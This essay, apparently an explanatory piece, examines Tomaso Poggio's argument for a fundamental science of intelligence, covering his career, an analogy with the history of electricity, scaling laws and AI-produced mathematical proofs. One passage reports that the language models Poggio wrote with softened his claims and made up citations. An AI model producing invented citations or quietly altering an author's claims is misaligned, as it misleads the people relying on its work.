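# Tomaso Poggio's case for a fundamental science of intelligence

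## What Poggio argues and how his position developed

Tomaso Poggio is an Italian physicist turned computational neuroscientist, someone who studies the brain as a thing that computes. He has worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) since 1981, studying how brains produce intelligence and how machines might. His complaint about today's artificial intelligence is that engineers have built systems that work very well, but no one can explain why. He calls that kind of work the engineering of intelligence. Alongside it, he wants a science of intelligence, meaning principles that explain intelligence in both brains and machines.

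### The argument in steps

Poggio and Gabrieli (2026), in *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, put the argument most compactly, in a blog post of 10 January. Broken into steps, it goes like this:

1. AI works. It writes code, analyzes genomes and translates languages.
2. Nobody can explain why it works as well as it does. Engineers got here by intuition and brute force.
3. Evolution has produced intelligence in brains, and engineering has produced it in machines.
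4. These two forms of intelligence cannot be unrelated, so the principles behind them are probably the same or closely connected.
5. Finding those principles is the way to AI that people can understand and therefore trust.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI works, so the case depends on the claim that brains and machines share principles. Poggio and Gabrieli give less argument for this claim than it needs. They seem to reason that brains and machines deal with the same world, so any structure in the world that lets one succeed should help the other too. That is reasonable, but it doesn't necessarily follow that they share principles. Birds and airplanes stay up by the same aerodynamics, while balloons fly by a different principle. Brains and AI systems could be alike in the way birds and airplanes are, or they could differ as birds and balloons do, and only a worked-out theory would settle which.

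The post names two candidate principles, sparse compositionality and genericity. A function is sparsely compositional if it is built from many simple functions that each use few variables. Genericity is a conjecture about why simple training methods find a usable signal in the functions worth learning. Poggio was more careful about both principles in Brain Inspired's *BI 229 Tomaso Poggio* (2026), a podcast interview released four days after the post, where he called it an open question whether sparse compositionality holds for the human brain. He also doubted that a theory of intelligence would ever be reduced to a few equations. He expects something closer to molecular biology, where the double helix explains how cells copy information without anyone writing down a law of nature.

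### Networks, training and generalization

The claim that nobody knows why AI works has a fairly precise meaning, but it takes a few basic terms to see it.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It consists of units loosely modeled on nerve cells. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple operation to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. A shallow network has a single layer of these units between input and output, while a deep network has many, each working on the output of the layer before.

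Training means adjusting the weights until the network does what its builders want. Poggio likes to explain it with knobs. Suppose the task is to sort photographs into a thousand categories. Nobody can write down the function that turns pixels into the right category, but there is a collection of photographs that people have already labeled. So one turns the knobs until the network gives the right labels for that collection. The usual way to turn them is gradient descent. If $L(w)$ is the network's error on the examples when its weights are $w$, the procedure works out which small change in each weight would lower the error, and then takes a small step that way:

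$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

Here $\nabla L(w)$ is the list of slopes, one per weight, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this many times, usually on a small random batch of examples each time (hence "stochastic" gradient descent). In a deep network it gets the slopes by backpropagation, which starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers one at a time. Poggio refused to use backpropagation for years.

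Generalization, or performing well on cases outside the training data, is the interesting thing, because a look-up table could get the training examples right.

In those terms, "nobody knows why it works" becomes three questions, which Synched's *Tomaso Poggio on Deep Learning Representation, Optimization, and Generalization* lists as the core of Poggio's research. Why do deep networks do better than shallow ones? Why does a method as crude as gradient descent find good weights? And why do networks with more weights than training examples generalize, when they could simply memorize the examples?

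### From the fly to a theory of shallow networks

Poggio came to these questions by studying how flies see. In his autobiographical chapter, *Tomaso A. Poggio* (2014), he describes joining Werner Reichardt's institute in Tübingen in 1971 to do this work. Reichardt had built a flight simulator in which a sensor measured how hard a tethered fly tried to turn, and the scene around the fly moved in response. From these measurements the two men derived equations for how a fly keeps itself pointed at a small dark object, and the equations later predicted the path of one free-flying fly chasing another. This is one of the clearest successes of theory in neuroscience, and it probably did much to shape his later scientific taste.

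In 1976 Poggio spent three months at MIT with David Marr, a British theorist of vision. Together they wrote that a complex system, whether a computer or a brain, should be understood at several levels: the hardware, the algorithms it runs, and the computation, meaning the problem those algorithms solve. Marr stressed how independent the levels are, as when a programmer works without knowing much about chips. Poggio came to think this was the wrong emphasis for brains. By September 2021, when he wrote the memo *From Marr's Vision to the Problem of Human Intelligence* (Poggio, 2021), he no longer believed that the framework strictly applies to the brain, and he wanted theorists to work on every level at once. He had also added learning as a further level.

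Learning has been the most constant subject of Poggio's career. He told Brain Inspired that he had always thought of it as the door to intelligence, though for about a decade he put it off in favor of easier problems such as depth perception. In 1990 he and the physicist Federico Girosi published a theory of learning as function approximation, which means fitting a function to examples so that it also predicts new ones. Once he had a theory, he felt free to apply it, and he did so to problems as varied as computer graphics, cancer detection from gene data, text classification, and financial markets. One system, built for Daimler-Benz, learned to spot pedestrians from about 200 examples. It made roughly three mistakes every ten seconds, which was a respectable research result but far too many errors for use in a car.

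All of this ran on shallow networks, and here Poggio's own account turns into a list of things he got wrong.

Poggio was sceptical of neural networks from early on. In 1988, when they were newly fashionable, he told Geoffrey Hinton, a leader of their revival, that there was nothing magical about neurons and that the field was statistics under a sexier name. Looking back in *Tomaso A. Poggio*, he still thought he had been mostly right, except that he had underestimated how a good metaphor draws good people into a field. In 2026 he told Brain Inspired, more bluntly, that he had been wrong to stick with shallow networks, which he had done because they worked as well as deep ones until about 2008.

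Waiting for a theory also held him back. His mathematics covered networks with one layer and gave no reason to add more, although the visual cortex plainly has a hierarchy of stages. He and the mathematician Steve Smale noted this puzzle in a 2003 review but left it unresolved. Poggio says he could not really take up deep networks until he had at least some idea of why depth should help. He now half regrets that habit.

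Poggio began working on object recognition in the early 1980s as a short project to disprove the idea that the visual cortex is a hierarchy, in which cells pass information up through stages of growing complexity. The idea seemed simplistic to him. In 1997 he and Max Riesenhuber simulated a small network of that kind, and it worked much better than he expected. It grew into HMAX, a family of models of the visual cortex that his group developed for years afterward.

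HMAX had many of the ingredients of a modern deep network, but it hardly learned. Its features were more or less pieces of images chosen at random, and only the last layer adjusted its weights in response to errors. Training the whole network would have required backpropagation, which Poggio did not believe a brain could carry out. He now says he was in a sense right about the biology but wrong not to use the method in machines. The episode is awkward for someone who argues that brains and machines share principles, because he rejected on biological grounds an algorithm that went on to power most of the progress in machine learning. His current answer is that neurons may implement some more general form of gradient descent. He has a model of how, and says experiments are needed to find out whether it is correct.

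### The bet on the brain, 2012 to 2016

Poggio's calls for a science of intelligence began before deep learning took off. In *Brains, minds, and machines*, a 2012 essay for The Times of Israel, he granted that programs like Apple's voice assistant Siri, then a novelty, would soon reach human level in narrow domains. But none of them could pass for a person, and he thought the problem of how brains generate intelligence was still far from solved. He proposed a new field, the "Science and Engineering of Intelligence", in which discoveries about the brain and work on machines would inform each other. The Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), which he directed at MIT with money from the US National Science Foundation, grew out of this campaign. Its purpose, according to Poggio's talk abstract in *Symposium*, was to understand human intelligence in computational terms and then to base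 an engineering practice on that understanding.

On 26 June 2015, Poggio (2015) observed in *What if* that deep networks were doing "more and more of everything quite well" and let himself dream that they already contained a basic answer he was searching for. But nine days later he argued for studying the brain.

That second essay, *A Science of Intelligence* (Koch and Poggio, 2015), introduced the Turing++ questions. Poggio wrote it with the neuroscientist Christof Koch, his first graduate student. They began from the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, which a machine passes if nobody can tell it from a human. They imagined showing a machine a photograph and asking questions that any child could answer, such as what the people are doing, whether they are friends or strangers, and what will happen next. A machine that answered well and explained its answers would satisfy Turing, but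 Koch and Poggio wanted more, because a giant table of what people usually say could in principle produce the same answers. Answering a Turing++ question therefore also requires identifying the algorithms that a human brain uses to understand the picture and the circuits that run them.

This standard is demanding, and odd if the goal is to judge machines, because a system that understood a photograph perfectly well by a method no brain uses would fail it. It makes sense only because Koch and Poggio had already narrowed the subject to human intelligence. They thought "intelligence" was too vague to study, with endless possible kinds, and that human intelligence was the one well-defined case. They argued that people would be able to judge the promise and dangers of AI once they understood the biology of their own minds.

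By April 2016 Poggio had warmed to deep learning but was still calling for a fundamental science of intelligence. Poggio (2016), in *Deep Learning*, traced the design of these networks back to studies of the visual cortex in the 1960s, but called the advances of the previous five years "exclusively an engineering feat", which he credited to faster computers, big labeled data sets and a few small technical improvements. He noted that several tricks hailed as breakthroughs a couple of years earlier already looked unnecessary. Still, he suspected that the networks might be building blocks for something brain-like. He answered the objection that no child learns from millions of labeled pictures with a rough calculation. A baby robot that shifted its gaze once a second, eight hours a day, would take in about ten million images in its first year. Views that follow one another closely usually show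 the same object, so the robot could use timing in place of some of the labels.

Poggio ended the essay by forecasting that the next phase of deep learning would have to be scientific, before another engineering cycle. He gave three reasons: curiosity, future engineering, and the need to build robots and AI that behave ethically. The third is an early form of what he now says about trust.

### After transformers

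The forecast failed, because what came next was another huge engineering cycle. In 2017 researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT and most other large language models, and it owed little directly to neuroscience. Poggio told Brain Inspired that this was the big surprise of his career, far more than the success of deep networks at image recognition in 2012, and that he did not grasp how powerful the models were until ChatGPT came out. He now calls them certainly intelligent by the standard of the Turing test. That is hard to reconcile with his 2014 claim that "really intelligent" machines, those able to pass a "full" Turing test, would have to wait for a new cycle of basic research, although he did specify a "full" test.

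Poggio had to change his case for studying the brain, and he openly acknowledged this. The 2021 memo reports an estimate from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind and an adviser to the Center, that the chance of engineers achieving intelligence without help from neuroscience had risen from 10% to about 50%. Poggio thought this still left a decent chance that neuroscience would help, but he also argued that the brain should be studied even if doing so never helps AI.

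He returned to these points in a talk in November 2022. Poggio (2022), in *Quest*, recalled that the Center had started with a bet that understanding the brain was worthwhile in itself and was also a path to AI. His best evidence had been the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the driving systems of the company Mobileye, which relied on reinforcement learning (learning by reward) and deep learning, both rooted in neuroscience. He knew both cases well because Hassabis and Mobileye's founder, Amnon Shashua, had been his postdocs, according to Politecnico di Milano's *AI Seminars 2024* (2024). Transformers did not fit this pattern. Their success also meant that several very different designs now worked well, so he asked whether these shared some principle that might explain human intelligence too. He compared this to flight. Someone who copies a bird may build a small thing that flies without knowing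 why it does, whereas someone who works out aerodynamics understands the bird and can design an airplane.

The idea of principles common to brains and machines appears early in Poggio's work. Smale opened a 2001 paper with a line from one of Poggio's reviews that put learning at the core of the problem of intelligence, both biological and artificial. Poggio also continued to see the brain as a route to AI. In the same 2022 talk he said his colleagues were doubling down on it, partly on an investor's reasoning that, with billions going into pure engineering, a small player should bet where others are not betting. But his order of explanation changed. In 2015 he proposed that people understand AI through the biology of their own minds. By 2026 he put mathematical principles first, with the brain as a later test of them. His own time shifted in the same direction: he says he long split it evenly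 between brains and artificial networks, but has tilted toward the networks in roughly the last five years.

Poggio's comparison with the history of electricity, now his favorite way to introduce the subject, also dates from these years. The earliest dated use is from winter 2018, in MIT Better World's *Plumbing the Depths of Neural Nets*, where he remarks that people had batteries before they understood what electricity was. The comparison had its present form by 29 June 2023. In *Comprendere l'IA* (2023), from FBK Magazine, which is published by an Italian research foundation, he said that deep learning consists of *aggeggi*, gadgets, that work without our quite knowing why, and that the field is now somewhere between Volta's battery and Maxwell's equations.

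Poggio's claims about the practical benefits of a theory also grew. In the abstract for his Milan talk of January 2024, he wrote that a theory of deep learning could solve many of AI's current problems, "such as explainability and control". The 2026 post refers to AI "we can trust" and introduces a series of posts drawn from a technical book, *Twenty-Six Lectures on the Foundations of Deep Learning*. On 1 September 2026, MIT Press published the English translation of *Brains Minds Machines*, a book for general readers that Poggio wrote in Italian with Marco Magrini. Its fifth and last chapter has a section titled "The Need for a Theory". CBMM, the center Poggio founded to study brains and machines together, is closing and has stopped holding events.

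## The argument from the history of electricity

Poggio uses the history of electricity partly as a lesson to himself. He told Brain Inspired that he regretted always waiting for a theory before trying anything out, then immediately brought up Alessandro Volta, because the people who came after Volta did not wait for a theory.

In Poggio's account, electricity before 1800 was just sparks and lightning. Then Volta invented the battery, which gave scientists their first steady current to study. Many discoveries followed in quick succession. Electrochemistry took fifteen or twenty years, and then came the laws of Ohm and Ampère, the link between electricity and magnetism, and Faraday's generator. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell produced a theory of electromagnetism. Until then, Poggio says, people did not really know what electricity was, but they still built motors and generators. After Maxwell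 came radio, television, radar and the ability to make electronic components, all of which depended on theory, though not only on Maxwell's. Poggio places today's AI somewhere between Volta and Maxwell, but says he doesn't know where.

Poggio calls this comparison a metaphor that nobody should take too literally. But he also expects a theory of intelligence to look more like molecular biology than like four equations, which weakens the comparison more than he admits. Maxwell's equations let engineers calculate what a device would do before they built it. The double helix explained how heredity works, but the first drug made by splicing DNA, human insulin, arrived almost thirty years later. Companies still have to test new drugs on people because no principle of biology predicts all the side effects. If a theory of intelligence resembles molecular biology in this way, it could be true and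 deep and still not let anyone determine whether a particular AI system is safe to use.

### Between Volta and Maxwell

The dates are right, but the sixty years between them involved much more theory than the short version suggests. Even the battery came out of a theoretical dispute. When telling the story at an earlier CBMM panel, the speaker (apparently Poggio) explained that Volta wanted to prove a rival professor, Luigi Galvani of Bologna, wrong. Galvani thought that electricity came from living tissue, so Volta built a source of it with nothing alive inside.

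After that, researchers discovered partial laws fairly steadily. In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted noticed that a current turns a compass needle, and André-Marie Ampère soon worked out the force between two currents. Georg Ohm published his law relating voltage, current and resistance in 1827. Michael Faraday found in 1831 that a changing magnetic field drives a current, which is how a generator works. Engineers used these laws; William Cooke, for example, could not get his telegraph to work over a long wire until he partnered with Charles Wheatstone, who understood how resistance affects a current.

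Work on Maxwell's theory also continued well after 1864. His paper had twenty equations, which Oliver Heaviside condensed into the famous four in the 1880s. Heinrich Hertz did not produce the radio waves they predict until 1887 and 1888. Meanwhile, a large electrical industry grew up with little need for Maxwell's theory. Poggio's favorite example of the boom is a firm run by Albert Einstein's father and uncle, which competed unsuccessfully to light the streets of Munich. But that firm dates from the 1880s, well after Maxwell's paper, and could rely on the work of Ohm and Faraday. The CBMM telling probably gives Maxwell's theory too much credit when it counts electric light among the results. Radio is the convincing example, since nobody was looking for radio waves until a theory predicted them.

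The history of electricity supports two claims. Partial laws improved existing machines, and a general theory later led to machines nobody had thought of. Poggio's promise that a science of intelligence will bring AI people can trust is closer to the first claim, so a relevant precedent would be a case where theory made an existing technology reliable.

### The Atlantic cable

The best example is probably the undersea telegraph. By the early 1850s operators had noticed that signals sent through long cables arrived late and smeared together. Faraday explained that an undersea cable stores charge because it is a copper core wrapped in insulation and surrounded by seawater. The whole length has to charge up before a clear signal appears at the far end.

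William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, turned this into mathematics in 1854 and 1855. If $v$ is the voltage at distance $x$ along the cable at time $t$, and each unit of length has resistance $R$ and capacitance $C$ (its ability to store charge), then

$$\frac{\partial^2 v}{\partial x^2} = RC\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial t}$$

This is the equation for heat spreading along a metal bar. It implies that the delay over a cable of length $L$ is proportional to $RCL^2$, so a cable twice as long has four times the delay. A thicker core reduces the delay by lowering $R$, and thick insulation around it keeps $C$ down.

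The equation also shows why a stronger battery is a poor fix. Doubling the voltage at one end doubles it at the other end at every moment, but the pulse stays just as smeared. A detector twice as sensitive would give the operator the same benefit without straining the insulation.

The Atlantic Telegraph Company's electrician, a surgeon named Wildman Whitehouse, had done his own experiments and rejected Thomson's law. The company laid a cable with a thin core, and Whitehouse drove it with induction coils at about 2,000 volts. When the cable opened in August 1858, Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting took about sixteen hours to send. The cable failed within about a month. Historians still argue over how much of this was Whitehouse's fault, because the cable had also been badly made and stored. But the cable that succeeded in 1866 had nearly three times as much copper per mile, operators read its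 signals with a sensitive detector Thomson had invented, and it carried about eight words a minute.

This is good evidence that theory can make a technology reliable. It is weaker evidence that a *fundamental* theory is needed, because Thomson did his analysis almost ten years before Maxwell's paper, using Ohm's law and mathematics borrowed from the study of heat. His equation left out a magnetic effect, which Heaviside later added. Thomson got the theory of cables he needed without knowing what electricity was.

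### What one case can show

The history of electricity shows that people can build useful things for decades before they have a general theory, and that the theory can still be worth having when it comes. It can't show that a theory always comes, because people who tell stories like this one pick technologies that ended up with a famous theory.

General anesthesia is a counterexample. Surgeons have used it since 1846, and researchers still disagree about how the drugs produce unconsciousness. It has become very safe anyway, through careful dosing, better drugs and constant monitoring. People could likewise come to rely on AI by testing and monitoring it closely, without being able to explain it.

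The two subjects also differ in a way that helps Poggio's case. Volta's successors had to guess what was happening inside a wire. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) points out that nothing about training a neural network is hidden. Researchers can record every weight and every step, and rerun the experiment as often as they like. The difficulty is the amount of data. Another difficulty is that every few months AI companies replace the models theorists are studying, whereas electricity stayed the same from 1800 to 1864.

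### Whether AI needs a theory

Poggio thinks a lot of people in AI do not want a theory. He said on Brain Inspired that some researchers like to try something and perhaps explain it later, or perhaps not at all, and that Geoffrey Hinton is more of the "not at all" kind. He also guessed, fairly confidently, that leading researchers at a company like OpenAI would say they don't need theory. Hinton's own remarks have been milder, and he has called the success of gradient descent in huge networks basically an empirical discovery, with some theory coming along.

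The best-known argument about this was in December 2017, at the machine learning conference then called NIPS. Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, was accepting a prize with Ben Recht for a ten-year-old paper on kernel machines, a family of shallow methods that Poggio had also worked on. In the speech's best-remembered line, reported by Synced (2017), Rahimi said, "Machine learning has become alchemy." He was complaining that the field had filled up with tricks that work but that nobody understands.

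In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called the charge insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He wrote that inventions have almost always come before the theory, and listed the telescope, the steam engine, the airplane, radio and the computer. He thought this was because theorists prefer simple problems and won't take on a messy one until it matters in practice. He also argued that insisting on theory does damage. Neural networks came with no guarantee that training would succeed, so researchers dropped them for over ten years in favor of methods they could prove things about, even though the networks worked.

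Poggio's long focus on shallow networks, which he had a theory for, is a good example of what LeCun was describing. But one problem with LeCun's list is that radio, though it came before information theory, came after Maxwell's equations and because of them. Whether the invention or the theory came first therefore depends on which theory is meant.

Rahimi was asking for less than LeCun thought. He wrote in *Response to Yann LeCun* that the problem was one of pedagogy and that "math for math's sake won't help". *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), a follow-up to the speech, makes the same point at more length. The speakers wanted better controlled experiments, like those physicists run, more than new mathematics. One of their examples was that merely changing the order in which a computer adds up numbers could send gradient descent to a dramatically different solution. An engineer would want to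 know that even if AI never gets a fundamental theory like Maxwell's.

The case for theory looks stronger when someone is trying to make a system fail. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post by a teacher of cryptography, also compares early secret codes, from before the field had a theory, to alchemy. People called one of them, the Vigenère cipher, unbreakable for about three centuries, until Friedrich Kasiski published a general way to break it in 1863. They had trusted it because nobody had broken it yet, which is a bit like trusting an AI system that has only passed tests.

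By 2026 theorists were more hopeful. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, Ganguli (2026) calls, much as Poggio does, for a single science of intelligence in brains and machines, built from physics, neuroscience and AI. Simon and colleagues mostly set brains aside and argue that a "mechanics" of learning is already taking shape. They admit that theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning, but they point to "local theories" that cover one small piece of the system and are already useful. One example is a set of rules for carrying training settings over from a small network to a large one, which spares companies the enormous cost of finding them again. Such a theory is much more like Thomson's cable equation than Maxwell's equations.

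Simon and colleagues also compare the empirical laws of deep learning to the laws of Ohm and Faraday. The main such law is the scaling law, which in its simplest form is

$$L(N) \approx L_\infty + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}}$$

where $L$ is the network's error, $N$ is its size (or the amount of data or computing power), and $L_\infty$ is the error that no amount of scale removes. The law fits well across many networks, but nobody can yet calculate the exponent $\alpha$ in advance for realistic networks. They have to measure it. If one wants to put AI on Poggio's timeline, that suggests somewhere around Ohm in 1827, with some good regularities and no account of where they come from.

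### Will scaling hit a wall?

One argument that AI needs a theory is that the current approach will soon stop producing progress. Poggio and Gabrieli call this approach brute force and "likely unsustainable". Poggio goes further in his draft textbook, *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), where he mentions his insistence that "scaling laws alone will hit a wall".

The scaling law does imply that progress gets expensive. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, halving the part of the error that scale can remove would take about a thousand times as much of whatever is being scaled. Further progress would still be possible, but at some point nobody will pay for it.

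AI as a whole kept advancing in 2026. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results found by its AI. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) called that day surely one of the biggest in the history of mathematics. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been a famous open problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems.

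This doesn't refute Poggio, because he was talking about scale *alone*, and no leading company relies only on that. Leading companies also train models to reason through problems with checkable answers, give them tools, and keep getting more out of the same computing power. The cost of reaching a given level of performance has also kept falling, which one would not expect if companies were only building bigger models.

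Poggio may well be right that scale alone is not enough, but that doesn't help his case much, because most of what the companies added to scale was more engineering. Theory helped in places, since companies use scaling laws to decide how to divide their computing power, but there was no sign in 2026 that AI needed a theory of intelligence to improve.

### The wager

Poggio told Brain Inspired that he has no good argument for why theory should matter in the future as it did for electricity. He sometimes worries that theory might be "dead forever" because the subject this time is intelligence itself, though he doesn't think it is.

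Poggio instead offers a bet, modeled on Blaise Pascal's argument that it is rational to live as if God exists, because the loss from wrongly betting against God is infinite. In his version, he argues that there is no point in betting that a superintelligence will take over within three to five years, and that it is much better to bet on a long period in which people and machines work together and people get smarter as a result.

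It isn't really Pascal's argument, since nothing infinite is at stake in it. The idea seems to be that one should plan for the futures in which one's plans make a difference. That is sensible, but it hides an assumption. Let $p$ be the probability that very capable AI arrives soon. Let $T$ be how much better it is to have worked on theory than on the best alternative if there turns out to be plenty of time, and let $U$ be how much better the alternative is if there doesn't. Then theory is the better bet when

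$$(1-p)\,T > p\,U$$

Poggio in effect sets $U$ to zero, on the grounds that nothing one does matters if the machines take over soon. But many things might matter in that case, such as better monitoring, stronger safety tests, or laws that slow AI development. Someone who thinks $p$ is large and that such measures would help should reject the wager. And even if there is plenty of time, $T$ isn't necessarily positive. Showing that it is would require an argument that theory is useful, which he says he doesn't have.

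Poggio's own $p$ is low. In January 2026 he recalled a poll taken about ten years earlier, at a meeting in Puerto Rico organized by the physicist Max Tegmark and others. The question was when AI would reach human level or beyond, though he wasn't sure of the exact wording. The average answer was about 25 years, or around 2040. Poggio said 50, or around 2065. He thought he would probably keep that estimate, but said it might happen faster, depending on what one counts.

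Even Poggio's own date leaves less time to develop a theory than his analogy suggests is needed. Maxwell came 64 years after Volta, and 64 years after 2012, when deep networks took off, is 2076. Poggio attributes part of the earlier delay to slow communication when news traveled by horse, and theorists are much quicker now. Simon and colleagues list ten open problems, including how to predict the exponents of scaling laws, and expect a theory to solve them within the next decade. If they are right, a usable theory would arrive by the late 2030s, just in time for the Puerto Rico average.

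If capable AI comes sooner than that, people will have to handle it the way they handle anesthesia, with testing and monitoring. A theory would be needed more urgently because the systems would be more powerful, but having one could no longer be a condition for using them. The AI systems themselves would probably do much of the work on the theory.

### If AI finds the theory

Poggio worries about this possibility too. He told Brain Inspired that language models or their successors, rather than people, might develop the theory, and that people might not be able to understand it.

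Poggio has already tried writing theory with AI. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) lists GPT-5 as his only co-author. The paper mostly combines standard constructions from computer science to support one of his two principles. An appendix contains a small error. It defines a NOT gate, which should turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, as a unit that outputs 1 when $-x \geq 1$. That never happens when $x$ is 0 or 1, so the gate always outputs 0. The threshold should be 0 instead of 1. Neither Poggio nor GPT-5 caught the error, which is harmless and easy to fix.

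In his lectures, which he wrote with Gemini and GPT, Poggio says that the core ideas are his. He would give the model a rough note, which it would expand and connect to other work. He found that it kept softening his more radical claims and could make up a citation as easily as it could summarize a theorem. It could not check the argument's consistency without his guidance.

That was in January 2026. By the autumn, AI was producing major proofs that people had trouble keeping up with. When OpenAI released its 372 results in October, Aaronson reported that people had understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, said the proof read like the work of someone on psychedelics. In November, Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had produced a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The proof runs to 17.4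 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026).

Another proof from the same month is more encouraging. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured, roughly, that if a polynomial whose inputs are all 0 or 1 has low degree, stays between 0 and 1, and isn't close to constant, then at least one input has a fair amount of influence on the result. This limits what quantum computers can do better than ordinary ones. A startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture with an internal Claude model, showing that for a polynomial of degree $d$ some input has an influence of at least about $1/d^6$.

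Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, admitted that he had not yet understood the proof of his own conjecture. He believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because other experts had read and understood it. He had first heard of the proof only several weeks earlier, and four researchers at MIT and Stanford had already written an exposition of it. So an AI can find a proof that people had failed to find for seventeen years, and people can understand it soon afterward, at least when the proof is short enough and enough experts care.

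A theory of intelligence would be harder to check than this. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but experiments are needed to test whether those assumptions are true of real networks or brains. Simon and colleagues expect human experts to stay involved for a while, working with AI. They argue that safety requires a theory people can understand, unless people are willing to let AI systems police themselves.

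An AI-written theory that nobody understood could still be useful. If it reliably predicted when a system would fail, engineers could use it the way telegraph operators used Thomson's detector, without being able to solve the equation behind it. But the operators could rely on Thomson, who understood the equation. Engineers using an AI-written theory might have only another AI to rely on, and Poggio wants a theory largely so that people don't have to trust machines they can't understand.

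## The argument from mathematics

Poggio already has two pieces of the theory he is asking for. He has a theorem about the first, sparse compositionality, which describes the functions that computers can run. The second, genericity, describes the functions that gradient descent can find and is still mostly a conjecture.

### Functions made of small functions

The puzzle begins with the curse of dimensionality. On Brain Inspired, Poggio gave the example of a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, which gives a function about a thousand input variables. To approximate an arbitrary function of that many variables to within 10%, a network may need $10^{1000}$ parameters, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ protons in the universe. So the functions that networks learn from pictures must have some special structure.

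Poggio found his candidate by asking why convolutional networks, which were designed for images, perform so much better than networks in which every unit receives every input. In a convolutional network, each unit receives input from only a small patch of the image, and units for different patches share the same weights. Poggio attributes the better performance to the small patches rather than the shared weights.

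*Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025), which Poggio co-wrote, turns this into a definition. A function of $d$ variables is compositionally sparse if it can be built from simpler functions that each take at most $c$ inputs, where $c$ is a small constant. The number of simpler functions may grow only polynomially with $d$. As a graph, such a function has a dot for each input and each simpler function, with arrows showing what feeds into each function. The arrows never form a loop, and no dot has more than $c$ arrows coming in. Poggio puts the practical limit on $c$ at about 40 inputs if each is 0 or 1, and about 14 otherwise.

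According to the theorem, every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. The proof starts from a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one cell at a time. What happens to a cell at each step depends only on a few nearby symbols and the machine's state, so a small function can describe it. Stacking a layer of these functions for every step of the computation gives a circuit of small logic gates. If a gate has too many inputs, it can be split into smaller gates. For example, a 12-input AND gate becomes 11 two-input AND gates in four levels. A program that takes polynomially many steps gives a circuit with polynomially many gates. Replacing each gate with a few artificial neurons then gives a deep network that computes the same function.

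The proof is sound, and computer scientists have known its main step for decades. Poggio adds the connection to deep networks. But the theorem has little bearing on networks of realistic depth, because a program that runs for a million steps unrolls into about a million layers, and actual networks have far fewer. Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, even includes a fixed depth in the definition. If that means the same depth for any number of inputs, the theorem fails, because a graph three levels deep with two inputs per dot can use at most eight variables.

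### A worked example

Suppose a function of eight variables has the form of a binary tree:

$$f = h_7\big(h_5(h_1(x_1,x_2),\,h_2(x_3,x_4)),\; h_6(h_3(x_5,x_6),\,h_4(x_7,x_8))\big)$$

Let $\varepsilon$ be the error one will accept and $r$ the smoothness of the functions, roughly the number of derivatives that stay bounded. Ignoring constants, the parameters needed are

$$N_{\text{shallow}} \approx \varepsilon^{-d/r}, \qquad N_{\text{deep}} \approx s\,\varepsilon^{-k/r}$$

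where $d$ is the number of inputs, $s$ the number of small functions, and $k$ the number of inputs to each. Here $d=8$, $s=7$ and $k=2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $r=1$, a shallow network needs $0.1^{-8}$, or 100 million parameters. A deep network wired like the tree needs $7 \times 0.1^{-2} = 700$.

The deep figure is somewhat too low, because errors add up through the tree. If each function passes on errors at full size, three levels turn 0.1 into 0.3. Keeping the total at 0.1 then takes about 6,300 parameters, which is still very few. The shallow figure is a worst case over all functions of eight variables with that smoothness, and some of them need far fewer parameters. For example, the sum $x_1 + \dots + x_8$ fits the same tree, and a shallow network can compute it with two units.

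With $r = 8$, the shallow network needs $0.1^{-1} = 10$ parameters and the deep one needs $7 \times 0.1^{-1/4}$, or about 12. So great smoothness also removes the problem, and depth no longer has an advantage.

### Could anything learn without it?

Poggio and Gabrieli claim that without sparse compositional structure "no finite learner could generalize beyond its training data". The smooth case is a good test of this, but generalization depends on the number of examples as well as the number of parameters. The statistician Charles Stone showed in 1982 that the best achievable mean squared error from $n$ noisy examples shrinks like $n^{-2r/(2r+d)}$. For compositional functions, *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves that the rate for deep networks depends on the largest number of inputs to any one of the small functions instead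 of on $d$. Ignoring constants again, a typical error of 0.1 on the eight-variable function then requires:

| What the learner can exploit | Parameters | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness $r=1$, no tree | 100 million | 10 billion |
| Smoothness $r=1$ and the tree | 700 | 10,000 |
| Smoothness $r=8$, no tree | 10 | 1,000 |
| Smoothness $r=8$ and the tree | 12 | 180 |

A learner with no information about the tree generalizes well from a thousand examples if the function is smooth enough. So the claim is false as most readers would understand it. Poggio could reply that whatever the learner learns runs on a computer, and is therefore compositionally sparse by his theorem. That is true, but it reduces the claim to the point that a computer can't learn a function it can't run.

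Smoothness probably isn't what makes vision learnable. For thousand-pixel pictures, the function that labels them would need something like a thousand bounded derivatives, yet it has to switch quite abruptly from "cat" to "dog". The structure Poggio proposes is a much more plausible explanation, though not the only possible one.

### Finding the function

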